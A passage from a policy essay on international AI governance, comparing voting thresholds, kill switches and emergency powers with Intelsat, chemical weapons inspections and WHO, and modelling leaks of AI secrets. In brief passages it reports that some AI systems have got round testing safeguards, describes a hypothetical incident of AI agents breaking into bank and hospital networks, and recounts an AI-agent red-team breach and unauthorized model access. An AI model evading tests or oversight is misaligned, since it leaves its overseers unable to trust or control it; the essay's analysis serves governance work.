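In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan made the related argument that adding guards at nuclear sites may reduce security. The guards can fail together, each relies on the others to stay alert, and managers who feel safer take greater risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for the first two mechanisms. Reliance on others could badly weaken a halt right. If each of the nine holders expected the rest to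 keep watch, and its chance of recognising a danger fell from 0.7 to 0.2, two or more would recognise the danger only 56% of the time.

A holder could also misuse its power, perhaps by stopping a rival's project so that its own companies can catch up, or by threatening to do so unless it gets a concession. If any one holder can order a stop, the most hostile government can do so alone. Requiring two votes still leaves a risk, because a hostile holder will always vote to stop and then needs only one honest mistake among the other eight, which happens in 7.7% of years. Requiring three votes cuts this to about 0.3%, and the group still stops 99.9% of real dangers. As a rough guide, the threshold should exceed the number of likely abusers by two.

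In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan, Bunn accepts that adding nuclear guards makes it more likely that one of them is working for terrorists, but adds that a larger force can forbid anyone to handle a critical task alone. Two-person rules are routine for nuclear weapons, and Russia's guard forces use three people. Giving more parties a say in AI decisions likewise brings in more potential saboteurs, but also makes it easier to require that several parties act together.

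### Who could block what in Intelsat

Real institutions seldom give each member an equal vote. Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite system, began in 1964 with votes in proportion to each country's investment. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives the United States 61.0% of the votes, Britain 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, and 15 smaller investors a combined 18.4%. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives the American share as 60.1%, but the treaty's figure fits the rules better. Newcomers could take up to 17% of the votes, which would have reduced a 61.0% share to 50.6% and a 60.1% share to just under half, and Forethought reports that the United States had a guaranteed majority.

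That majority let the United States win any ordinary vote, although a meeting could be held only if other members with at least 8.5% of the votes attended. Fourteen kinds of important decision, including budgets, large contracts, satellite launches and charges for using the system, needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percentage points. No ally had that many alone. Britain had enough when combined with either France or West Germany, but France and West Germany together had only 12.2.

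Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 points, less than the additional 12.5 the United States needed for an important decision, so the European members could block one by staying united. For some decisions on satellite design, budgets, contracts and launches, the additional requirement fell to 8.5 points if the committee had not agreed within 60 days. The United States could then win with Canada, Australia and Japan alone. Even after the delay, no single ally's support was enough, as Britain's 8.4 points fell 0.1 short.

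Admitting more members would have weakened the European veto, which is the opposite of the effect predicted in the safety objection to wider membership. The new votes would have added possible partners without changing the number of points required, so newcomers holding their full 17% could have supplied the additional 12.5 points without Europe.

In practice, members made most decisions unanimously, according to Forethought. The permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped the American share at 40%, so the United States could no longer win a vote alone.

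### Voting and kill switches in Forethought's proposal

In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the research group Forethought suggests that a coalition modelled on Intelsat and led by the United States should develop AGI and ban frontier training outside the project. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later without a founder's rights, and countries that stay out but follow the rules would receive some equity. Forethought admits that this membership is unjust to most of the world's population, but suspects that nothing broader is feasible.

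Votes are allocated by equity. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Most decisions need a simple majority. Major decisions, such as releasing model weights, deploying a model or setting the values it should follow, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine).

| System and decision | What it needs | Who can block it |
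|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, ordinary | Majority of votes cast | The United States |
| Intelsat, important | US votes plus 12.5 points | The United States, or a united Europe |
| Intelsat, some important decisions after 60 days | US votes plus 8.5 points | The United States, or Europe with Canada, Australia or Japan |
| Forethought, ordinary | Majority of votes | The United States |
| Forethought, major | Two thirds of votes and six of nine founders | The United States, any four founders, or members with over a third of the votes |
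| Forethought, keeping data centres running | No vote | Any founder with a kill switch |

The requirement that six founders agree matters more than the share of votes. The other eight founders hold only 15% of the equity, so they could not block a major decision by votes alone. Companies may also buy equity but get no votes, which could raise the American share of the votes. If owners without votes held 22% of the equity, the United States alone would have two thirds of the votes. Yet the draft treaty in the proposal's appendix leaves out the founders' requirement and keeps only the two-thirds vote. If it took effect as written, the United States could release a model's weights with the support of newcomers and over the objections of all eight of its original partners.

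The draft's list of major decisions also omits starting a large training run. The project would have to follow a safety policy approved by two thirds of the votes, but within that policy the United States could apparently authorise a run alone. If training more capable systems is the main danger, and releasing them a later one, the strict rule applies too late.

The kill switches work in the other direction. The project would spread its data centres across the founders' territory, with half in the United States, and leaders of all nine founders would have access to the switches. Forethought includes them mainly so that the allies can respond if the United States seizes the data centres after creating AGI. They would be of little use if the American government could disconnect the switches on its own soil, and the draft treaty doesn't mention them.

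If any founder can use a switch alone, the earlier assumptions imply a false stop about every 12 years. The proposal doesn't say who may restart the system. If restarting is an ordinary decision, the United States could order it at once, and the founder who stopped the system could stop it again. A founder willing to keep doing this would have a veto over every model the project runs, including one that was defending hospitals or power grids against an attack.

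Requiring two founders would prevent most of this and would barely weaken the protection against an American takeover. If each of the eight other founders has the same 0.7 chance of recognising the danger, at least two would recognise it 99.9% of the time. But they might still hesitate to act, because all eight have close ties to the United States and several rely on it for their defence. If they all hesitated, lowering the threshold to one would not help.

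## Can a broad body authorise emergency action in advance?

A broad body can grant a pre-authorised emergency power, which is authority that a small body or a single official may use when a defined trigger occurs. The broad body votes on the rules before any emergency, whereas the delay objection assumes that everyone with a share in the decision has to vote after one has begun. If this worked for AI, a hundred countries could help decide when someone may shut a model down, without anyone having to wait for a hundred replies during the emergency.

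### What the rules have to settle

The rules first define the trigger, which is the event or finding that makes the emergency power available. Someone has to declare that the trigger has occurred, and whoever does so has much of the discretion, because few emergencies match their legal definition exactly. The rules also list the permitted measures, such as demanding a developer's logs or suspending a single model, and set a time limit on them. Reviewers later check whether the danger was real and whether the delegate followed the rules, and the broad body needs a way to remove a delegate who broke them.

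Members can keep some control in the meantime through a reverse vote, in which a measure goes ahead unless enough members object. Absent, undecided and slow members therefore help it pass, unlike in an ordinary vote, where a measure fails unless enough members support it.

### Chemical weapons inspections

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state that suspects another of breaking the treaty can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site on the other's territory. Preparations begin at once, and the treaty's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of all its members vote to do so within 12 hours because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive.

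Blocking an inspection takes three quarters of the Council's 41 members, or 31 votes. If the accuser and the accused both sit on the Council, only 39 governments can vote, so the inspection proceeds if nine of them do nothing. Even if each of the 39 voted to block with probability 0.6, independently of the others, they would stop fewer than 1% of inspections. Slow replies, which cause most of the delay under unanimity, make blocking even harder here because objections must arrive within 12 hours. If governments take a day on average to reply, as in the earlier waiting-time model, only about 15 of the 39 would answer in time.

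The permitted measures are limited to establishing facts. Inspectors have up to 84 hours and must be as unintrusive as they can. The Council then reviews their report and considers whether the accuser abused its right. If so, the accuser may have to pay some of the cost.

No state is known to have requested such an inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) cites researchers who documented at least 336 chemical attacks in the Syrian civil war and attributed about 98% of them to the Assad government. Governments did have another option, because the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty's inspections, can also investigate alleged attacks. According to the International Peace Institute (2017), it needs less than 24 hours to deploy a team. Still, a reverse vote only removes obstacles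 after someone has made a request, so it doesn't help a government that is afraid to accuse a powerful neighbour or to be wrong in public.

The OPCW's history also shows that the power to remove an official can be abused. In 2002 its members voted out the first director-general, José Bustani, after the United States campaigned for his removal, and an international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. A delegate who can lose the job by offending one large member may hesitate to act in the cases that matter most.

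### Health emergencies

The World Health Organization gives one person, its Director-General, the power to declare emergencies. Amendments to its International Health Regulations, in force since September 2025, added "pandemic emergency" as the highest level, above the existing international health emergency.

An early test came on 15 May 2026, when the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Ebola disease and Uganda confirmed an imported case. The Director-General consulted both governments and declared an international emergency on 17 May, though not a pandemic emergency, according to WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). In 2014 the same step came 138 days after the first report. No Director-General had previously declared an emergency before convening the expert committee (WHO 2026), whose advice followed on 22 May. It is unclear how much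 the amendments contributed, since the main difference from 2014 seems to have been that the Director-General was willing to act before convening the committee.

The quick declaration did not contain the disease. By 17 November there were 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths in the Congo, and WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) identifies rising insecurity as the greatest obstacle to expanding the response. A slower declaration might have made the outcome even worse. But the Director-General can only make recommendations, and the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* stresses that these remain non-binding under the reforms.

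The time limit appears to work. Recommendations lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them. The committee met again over the summer and in November, when it advised keeping the emergency in place.

### Uniting for Peace

The UN General Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace procedure in 1950. It passes authority from the small Security Council to the broader Assembly when a permanent member's veto stops the Council from dealing with a threat to peace. Any nine of the Council's 15 members, or a majority of all UN members, can call an emergency session of the Assembly within 24 hours, and permanent members cannot veto the call.

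In 1956 Britain and France vetoed Security Council resolutions on Israel's invasion of Egypt and began their own attack on Egypt the next day. Within days the UN General Assembly set up a peacekeeping force. On 25 February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine. The Council called an emergency session of the Assembly two days later, and on 2 March the Assembly demanded a Russian withdrawal by 141 votes to 5. The Assembly has 193 members and acted within five days of the veto, which is evidence against the idea that large bodies are always slow. Russia ignored the demand, which wasn't binding because the Assembly can only make recommendations.

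| Design | Who can start it | Speed | Permitted measures | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection | Any member state | Inspectors may arrive 12 hours after notice | Establishing facts at a site | None known |
| WHO emergency | The Director-General | 2 days in 2026, 138 days in 2014 | Non-binding recommendations | Repeated |
| Uniting for Peace | Nine Council members or a majority of UN members | 24 hours to convene, 5 days from veto to vote in 2022 | Non-binding recommendations | Repeated |

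None of these powers lets anyone order a factory, a laboratory or an army to stop. Governments have accepted fast procedures where the measures are mild, and an order to shut down a commercial AI model would be much stronger. The three designs show that a body with broad membership can allow quick action, but they provide no precedent for the power an AI emergency might require.

### The Emergency Platform

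In 2021 UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an Emergency Platform, a set of protocols for bringing together governments, UN agencies, international lenders, companies and civil society to coordinate a response to "complex global shocks" of any kind. In the first version, it would have started automatically in any crisis of sufficient scale. The United Nations' *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023) added detail and proposed that the General Assembly give the Secretary-General standing authority to convene the platform. Its list of possible shocks included large-scale destructive activity in cyberspace and unforeseen events, so a major AI incident could have qualified.

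The proposal let the delegate, the Secretary-General, decide both when an emergency began and when it was over. The Secretary-General would consult the presidents of the Assembly and, where appropriate, the Security Council, along with the relevant national authorities, but would decide alone whether to start an emergency platform. That decision would take into account the crisis's severity, reach and complexity and whether existing arrangements could cope. Hoffman (2024), in *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform*, points out that this would be a qualitative judgement, not one based on numerical thresholds. Each platform would run for a finite period, which the Secretary-General could extend. The Assembly would receive regular reports but had no express right to end a platform.

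However, the power was only to convene people and press them for commitments. According to Hoffman, most governments liked the idea, although some had reservations and wanted more clarity. Shortly before the summit that was to approve it, Hoffman expected governments to agree on some kind of coordination mechanism, but its trigger and funding were still in doubt.

The UN General Assembly's *The Pact for the Future*, adopted without a vote in September 2024, asks the Secretary-General only to "consider approaches" to strengthening the UN's response, "within existing authorities and in consultation with Member States", according to the draft text published by the United Nations. It contains neither a platform nor a standing authority. The United Nations' *Action 54(a)* lists the follow-up as an internal task team, a short paper completed by mid-2025, and consultations with governments planned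 for the end of that year.

Governments have delegated authority over disease and chemical weapons, where they can roughly foresee how the delegate will use it. They declined to delegate even the Emergency Platform's mild power over emergencies in general, apparently in large part because its trigger was so broad. An AI procedure would be narrower, but AI can cause harm in finance, health, energy and war, so governments might see it as another open-ended grant of authority.

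### Do emergency powers become permanent?

A delegate may also keep its powers after the danger has passed. *International authority and the emergency problematique* (Kreuder-Sonnen, 2019) describes how the Security Council, the WHO and the European Union stretched the limits of their authority during large crises. A book by Kreuder-Sonnen follows six such episodes, and E-International Relations' *International Organizations’ Emergency Powers* summarises what happened at the Security Council and the WHO.

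After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council began to impose permanent legal duties on all states, in effect acting as a world legislature. It did so again in 2004 to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists, and the practice became normal. The Council also put terror suspects on sanctions lists without giving them any legal remedy, but opponents of the lists won concessions. Human rights groups and a group of states objected, the EU's highest court in 2008 struck down the European measures that applied the sanctions, and the Council gradually added protections for the people listed.

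The WHO's record is similarly mixed. It took on new powers during the SARS outbreak, and its members later made many of them permanent. After its handling of swine flu caused a backlash, members restricted its authority. Margaret Chan was Director-General both then and during the slow response to Ebola in 2014, and the backlash probably made her more cautious about Ebola.

The most powerful states wanted to keep both of the Security Council's new powers, so their influence cannot explain why only one power survived intact. Kreuder-Sonnen argues that a power lasts if its defenders can persuade others that it is proportionate. This is harder once fear of the danger has faded and when the measures violate individuals' rights rather than burden states. The University of Jena's *Research Projects* states the finding more strongly, saying that such powers tend to become normal over time unless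 opponents manage to portray them as disproportionate.

This theory gives reason to worry that emergency powers over AI would likely stay in place. The danger would probably seem acute for years, and the costs of monitoring data centres or suspending models would fall mainly on companies and states.

The evidence is less damaging to powers granted in advance. In most of these episodes, an organisation took new authority during the crisis, under rules that didn't provide for it. Kreuder-Sonnen notes that international organisations lack real emergency constitutions, so they tend to use emergency powers informally and secretively. An agreed list of measures with an end date could remedy this. But a legal emergency power may also tempt officials to call more things emergencies. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen, in *Securitization and emergency governance in global health*, call this a slippery slope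 and look for institutional ways to contain it.

One option is to use different voting rules for starting a suspension and for continuing it. Suppose a council of 15 governments is deciding whether to prolong a suspension, and each independently has a 40% chance of thinking it still necessary. If renewal needs eight votes, it passes 21% of the time. Under a reverse vote, where the suspension continues unless three quarters of the council object, it continues 91% of the time, even though the governments' opinions are the same. A reverse vote is therefore useful for the first few days but dangerous after that.

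### Emergency plans for AI

Chatham House recommends that governments draft agreements on AI before a crisis and keep them ready. Its model is the 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, which covers hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases. American-led negotiators had a full draft years before governments were ready to adopt it. The AI agreements would be modular, so governments could pick the parts that fit the sector and the institutions involved. Crossing a pre-agreed "red line" would activate particular protocols. For example, the use of AI to design a biological weapon could trigger a duty to report the threat.

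A draft treaty saves negotiating time, but governments still have to consent to it during the crisis. Chatham House concedes that using such a treaty would remain "dependent on context and political will in the moment". Its proposals for national law come closer to authorising action in advance. Under pre-defined conditions, a government would automatically gain the power to demand data from companies and temporarily restrict their operations, subject to judicial limits and strict transparency. Some international bodies could also act without waiting for a new consensus. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, already has crisis arrangements it could extend to shocks caused by AI.

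These tools address the worry about speed better than the complaint about exclusion. National powers are most useful to the few countries that host developers and data centres, and Chatham House thinks technical response teams are most feasible among allies. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves expect that parties left out of the preparations "will have policy change imposed on them". A pre-authorised power meets the case for wider decision rights only if the countries subject to it help to write it.

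Other recent proposals contain only some of the necessary parts. The companies that signed the Paris declaration promised shutdown mechanisms but no outside trigger, and Forethought proposes kill switches but doesn't say who may restart the system. Mia Mottley's idea of making a cut-off "a condition of the sale" would authorise emergency action in advance by contract. It needs no treaty, and a small country could ask for it now, although a developer could refuse to sell on those terms.

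### Writing a trigger for an unfamiliar danger

A trigger based on harm is simple to state but may be met too late to leave much time to act. Suppose an AI-run attack starts on one computer and the number of infected machines doubles every hour. It reaches 200,000, roughly the first-day toll of the WannaCry ransomware, after 17.6 hours. A trigger set at 10,000 machines is met after 13.3 hours, which leaves little more than four hours to act. A trigger set at 100 machines leaves 11 hours, but ordinary malware routinely infects that many.

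Tests of what a model can do might give earlier warning, but only of dangers that someone has thought to test for. According to the 21 leaders' September appeal, some systems have got round testing safeguards, so a trigger based on test results would be unreliable for them. Detection is also a problem because, as Chatham House observes, most AI runs on private infrastructure that public authorities cannot see into. Chatham House suggests that outside monitors watch for unusual behaviour through public interfaces until governments can agree on something better.

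A vague trigger, such as "a serious threat to public safety", covers unfamiliar dangers but leaves nearly everything to the delegate's judgement. The chemical weapons treaty avoids this trade-off by letting a state's request start the inspection process, and the inspectors find out afterwards whether the suspicion was justified. This can work because an unnecessary inspection does little damage. A similar approach for AI could let one government's alert trigger a demand for information but require several alerts for a suspension.

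### A hypothetical incident, hour by hour

Suppose that 120 countries have signed such an agreement and elected a council of 15 governments and a director. One alert from a council member lets the director demand a developer's logs. Two alerts permit a 72-hour suspension of a model. The council can cancel the suspension within six hours with 12 votes, or renew it with eight. If each member independently had a 1% chance of raising a false alarm in any year, at least two members would raise one in the same year about once in a hundred years. Everything in the following table is invented.

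| Time | Event | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | A bank finds AI agents moving money through its systems | None yet |
| Hour 2 | The bank's government files an alert, and the director demands the developer's logs | One alert permits a demand for information |
| Hour 3 | A second government files an alert after the same agents enter a hospital network | Two alerts permit suspension |
| Hour 4 | The director suspends the model in all member countries, except for essential services on a list agreed in advance | Suspension for up to 72 hours |
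| Hour 10 | Three governments have objected, so the suspension stands | Twelve objections needed to cancel |
| Hour 20 | The logs show that some of the attacks come from a copy of the model on servers in a non-member country | No power there |
| Hour 76 | Six governments vote to renew, and the suspension lapses | Eight votes needed to renew |
| Day 30 | The council publishes a review, and the 120 members may vote on removing the director | Review and removal |

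If the suspension had needed a majority of the 15-member council, the eighth vote would have arrived around hour 20 on average, 16 hours after the director's order. If the number of compromised systems doubled every four hours, it would have grown 16-fold in those 16 hours. A unanimous vote would have taken until about hour 83.

The procedure would correct mistakes poorly. If the director suspended a harmless model that thousands of businesses relied on, and every council member wanted to reverse the order, the twelfth objection would arrive after an average of 36 hours, long after the window had closed. The twelve-objection threshold comes from a treaty about inspections and is too high for shutdowns. Letting a simple majority cancel the order at any time would cut the average wait to about 17 hours, which is still long for a business that cannot operate. Preventing harm would therefore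 depend largely on the list of exempt services.

Several steps also depend on things the council doesn't control. The order at hour 4 has no force unless members have passed laws requiring companies on their territory to obey it. If the developer's home country had not joined, the director could stop the service in member countries but could not make the developer switch the model off or hand over its logs. If the developer did comply at hour 2, the logs could show exactly how the agents broke into a bank, and the director would have to decide how much to share with 15 governments, some of which might want to use the method themselves.

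## Do secrets and dangerous capabilities leak as access widens?

The second premise of the safety objection is that if more parties take part in decisions about frontier AI, more people will know its secrets, and sooner or later one of them will pass something on. Deciding how much of a developer's logs to share with 15 governments is one case of this problem. How much harm a leak does depends on what the person responsible knows.

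### What can leak, and what it gives the recipient

A leak of model weights gives away the most, because the recipient gets a working model without needing to know how the developer made it. But running the model still takes expensive chips, and the stolen copy doesn't improve when the developer trains a better one. A trillion weights fill about a terabyte at one byte each, so nobody can memorise them, and the developer has some chance of noticing the transfer.

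Training methods are the techniques that make a model cheaper to train or more capable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats securing these "algorithmic secrets" as a separate problem from securing weights. A criminal gang could do little with them, but a rival that already trains large models could use them in every later model it makes. An engineer can memorize the most important ones.

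Knowledge of weaknesses covers unrepaired flaws in common software and ways around a model's safeguards. Using it takes few resources, but it loses most of its value once someone fixes the problem. Publishing a fix can also reveal the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with public weights, turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes.

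Knowing that something is possible can also help a rival. After Hiroshima, every government knew that an atomic bomb could work, which removed the largest doubt about paying for one. AI developers reveal the same kind of information whenever they show what a new model can do. People who vote on a model's release need to know what it can do, so developers could hardly hide this from them. But voters don't need the weights, and they usually don't need the training methods.

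### How the risk grows with the number of insiders

Suppose each insider (anyone with access to a secret) has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n insiders leaks it within a year is then 1 − 0.999^n, the same formula as for the unilateralist's curse. The table shows how this chance changes when 200 delegates from other countries also become insiders.

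| Insiders at first | Yearly chance of a leak | With 200 delegates | Average wait for the first leak | With 200 delegates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 25.9% | 10 years | 3.3 years |
| 1,000 | 63% | 70% | 12 months | 10 months |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 99.4% | 2.4 months | 2.3 months |

Giving a few hundred foreign delegates access to a secret greatly raises the risk of a leak if 100 people already share it, but barely raises it if 5,000 do. A company that already gives thousands of employees access can't plausibly blame the delegates for that risk.

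However, the table shows only the chance of at least one leak, not the average number of leaks. The 200 delegates raise that average by 0.2 a year in every row (200 × 0.001). If the first leak puts the secret on the internet, later ones hardly matter. But if it goes to a single spy agency, a second leak to a criminal gang creates a new danger, and the delegates add as much risk for the large group as for the small one.

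Delegates may also be more likely to leak than employees, since some work for governments that want the information. If each delegate had a 1% chance of leaking each year, adding 200 of them to the secret with 100 insiders would raise the yearly chance of a leak from 9.5% to 88%. A delegate under orders to report everything home will almost certainly leak. To keep a secret from one particular government, whether that government has a delegate with access matters much more than the total number of delegates.

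### Where a leak rate could come from

The 0.1% is an assumption. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate such a rate from three scandals in American government agencies: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, unsound forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis.

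| Scandal | People Grimes counted as insiders | Years before exposure | Estimated leak rate per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 0.0245% |

Grimes assumed that by the time each scandal came out, the chance of exposure had reached at least one half. At the lowest resulting exposure rate, a plot with more than about 2,500 members has over a 5% chance of coming out within five years. For the chance to stay under 5% over a century, the plot could have no more than 125 members.

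Even the highest of these rates is about a quarter of the assumed 0.1%. At these rates, the simple model gives 1,000 insiders a yearly leak probability of 0.4% to 22%, not 63%. The contrast between small and large secrets also disappears at the lowest rate, where 200 delegates add 0.08 percentage points to the yearly risk whether they join 100 insiders or 5,000. Delegates therefore add less risk to a large secret than to a small one only if the large secret's insiders are already likely to leak it.

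Grimes's own formula differs slightly from the simple model because it treats the probability of at least one leak in a year as the average number of leaks. That probability can't exceed 1, so the formula never puts the yearly risk of exposure above 63%, however many people know. For 5,000 insiders, each with a 0.1% chance of leaking in a year, it gives 63%, while the simple model gives 99.3%. The difference is negligible for small groups with low leak rates, but not for the largest plots in the paper. For a faked moon landing involving 411,000 people, Grimes calculates that exposure would be 95% certain after 3.7 years, while the simple model gives 1.8 years.

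Readers found a different error, which affects groups whose size changes over time. Grimes fixed it in a *Correction* (2016) and maintained that the conclusions still held. In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), one critic was suspicious of a method whose conclusions could stay the same despite a major mathematical error.

The data are a bigger problem than the mathematics. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that Grimes could sample only plots that had come to light. Nobody can count the plots that stayed secret, so his estimated leak rates may be too high. They may also be too low, because Grimes used high estimates of the number of insiders to be generous to the plotters. For PRISM, he counted all 30,000 NSA staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about the programme. It is unclear which error is larger.

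Hagen's second criticism is useful for AI because it separates the size of an organisation from the number of people who can reach its secrets. A developer with 5,000 employees might let only 50 of them handle the weights. If the developer gave 200 delegates the same access, the number of insiders in the leak model would rise to 250. If the delegates could only read test results, the number of insiders with access to the weights would stay at 50.

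### Spies in shared nuclear projects

During the Second World War, Britain sent about two dozen scientists to Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The Americans relied on Britain to vet them. One of them, the German-born physicist Klaus Fuchs, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and Soviet scientists tested a close copy four years later. The case supports the safety objection because there were sensible reasons to include a trusted ally, and doing so still let in a spy.

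Keeping the British out would not have kept the secret, though, because at least two Americans at Los Alamos, the physicist Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass, also spied for the Soviet Union. Several thousand people worked there, so the known rate of spying was much higher among the two dozen British scientists, one of whom was a spy, than among the Americans. But one case is too few to estimate a leak rate for allies.

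Another leak came from Urenco, a company that Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up in the early 1970s to enrich uranium for power stations. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in Amsterdam for a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner, and his job included translating German centrifuge documents. He went home in late 1975 with designs and knowledge of the suppliers, and helped Pakistan enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

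Pakistan had no seat or vote in Urenco, and Khan got in through a contractor's job. But the partnership contributed to the leak, because engineers in three countries had to exchange documents and someone had to translate them. Any project in which several countries build AI models together would have the same weakness. A council that only votes on releases would have much less need to share technical documents. The sales to Iran, Libya and North Korea also show that counting only the first recipients of a leak understates the harm, since each of them can pass the secret on.

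### Did civilian nuclear aid spread weapons?

Fuchs and Khan took secrets without permission, but nuclear powers have also openly given other countries reactors, materials and training for peaceful use. Their agreements allow a statistical test of whether sharing a technology spreads its dangerous uses. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. Fuhrmann found that even apparently innocuous help, such as training scientists, raised the likelihood.

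Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) responded to these findings in *Correspondence*, and the dispute continued. In separate research, Matthew Kroenig linked the spread of nuclear weapons to a narrower category of "sensitive" assistance, which covers bomb designs and the technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. If that category causes most of the harm, a supplier could provide many other kinds of assistance at little risk.

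*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) examines nuclear power programmes instead of agreements, with one observation per country per year from 1954 to 2000. The results depend on whether reactors still under construction count as a programme.

| What counts as a nuclear power programme | Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme, with one | Yearly chance without one | p-value |
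|---|---|---|---|
| A reactor in operation | 0.17% (592 observations) | 0.25% (5,606 observations) | 0.70 |
| A reactor in operation or under construction | 0.51% (780 observations) | 0.20% (5,418 observations) | 0.10 |

With the broader definition, countries with a programme have two and a half times the risk, but the p-value means that chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. The percentages also come from very few events. They imply that about 15 weapons programmes were started in all, including one in a country with an operating reactor and four in countries with a reactor operating or under construction. One of the four is Iran, which had suspended work on its reactor before it began its weapons programme. Without Iran, the 0.51% would fall to roughly 0.4%.

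Countries that build reactors are also richer and more industrialised than most, which could help them to build bombs. Miller ran nine statistical models, most of which controlled for such differences. None showed a significant effect on weapons programmes, and in seven the estimated effect was to reduce them. With so few cases, the tests could easily miss a moderate effect, as Miller acknowledges, but they are evidence against a large one.

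Miller's explanation is that a power programme makes a bomb technically easier but politically harder to build. Foreign intelligence agencies watch the reactors and purchases, and the country comes to depend on fuel and equipment that suppliers can withhold. In 1978 the United States made its nuclear exports conditional on inspections of all the buyer's nuclear facilities, and the main group of supplier countries followed in 1992. On this account, the aid did little harm partly because people who feared it had attached conditions to it.

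Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right, because they measured different things. Fuhrmann's data include more than twenty countries that signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Miller leaves out research reactors, although India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in one that Canada had supplied. Some of the link that Fuhrmann found may also exist because governments that already wanted a bomb sought civilian help.

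The nuclear record suggests more caution about teaching people to build dangerous AI systems than about selling an AI service that the supplier can monitor and cut off. Hardly any of these countries received a vote or any other decision right over the supplier's own nuclear programme, so the studies can't show whether such a right would have spread weapons.

### Leaks and copying in AI

Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum got access on the day the company announced the restricted release. Screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). One member of the group was reportedly a contractor for an outside company that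 worked with Anthropic (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", as quoted in Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). The unauthorized users had reportedly used the model regularly, though not for hacking. The restriction apparently failed on its first day, which strongly supports the view that every additional partner is another way in. But they were using the model on someone else's computers, and the company could end that access. Nobody reported a theft of the weights, which would have been permanent.

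Outside software was also the weak point in October 2026, when AI agents belonging to researchers at a firm called Cathedral entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). The researchers reported what they had found. According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), Anthropic confirmed that the researchers reached some sales, personnel and IT data, including internal messages. The company said that they did not reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude, and that its own monitoring had already detected some of the activity.

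Employees have stolen AI secrets as well. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. Like Hall and Greenglass, Ding already worked inside the project, so a rule against foreign delegates would not have stopped him.

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking into anything. In a method called distillation, a developer collects a large number of another model's answers and trains its own model on them. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. Distillation doesn't yield the original weights, and the original model's developer can close suspicious accounts. But distillation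 is possible because frontier companies sell their models widely to the public, and keeping a country off a governing body doesn't stop its companies from posing as customers.

These leaks came through contractors, vendors, employees and customers. None is known to have come through a government's delegate to a decision-making body, but hardly any such delegates have had access to frontier secrets, so this is weak evidence that giving them access is safe. Developers already have many leaks to fix, and a new group of people with access to a restricted model would need at least the protections that failed with Mythos.

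### What secrecy buys

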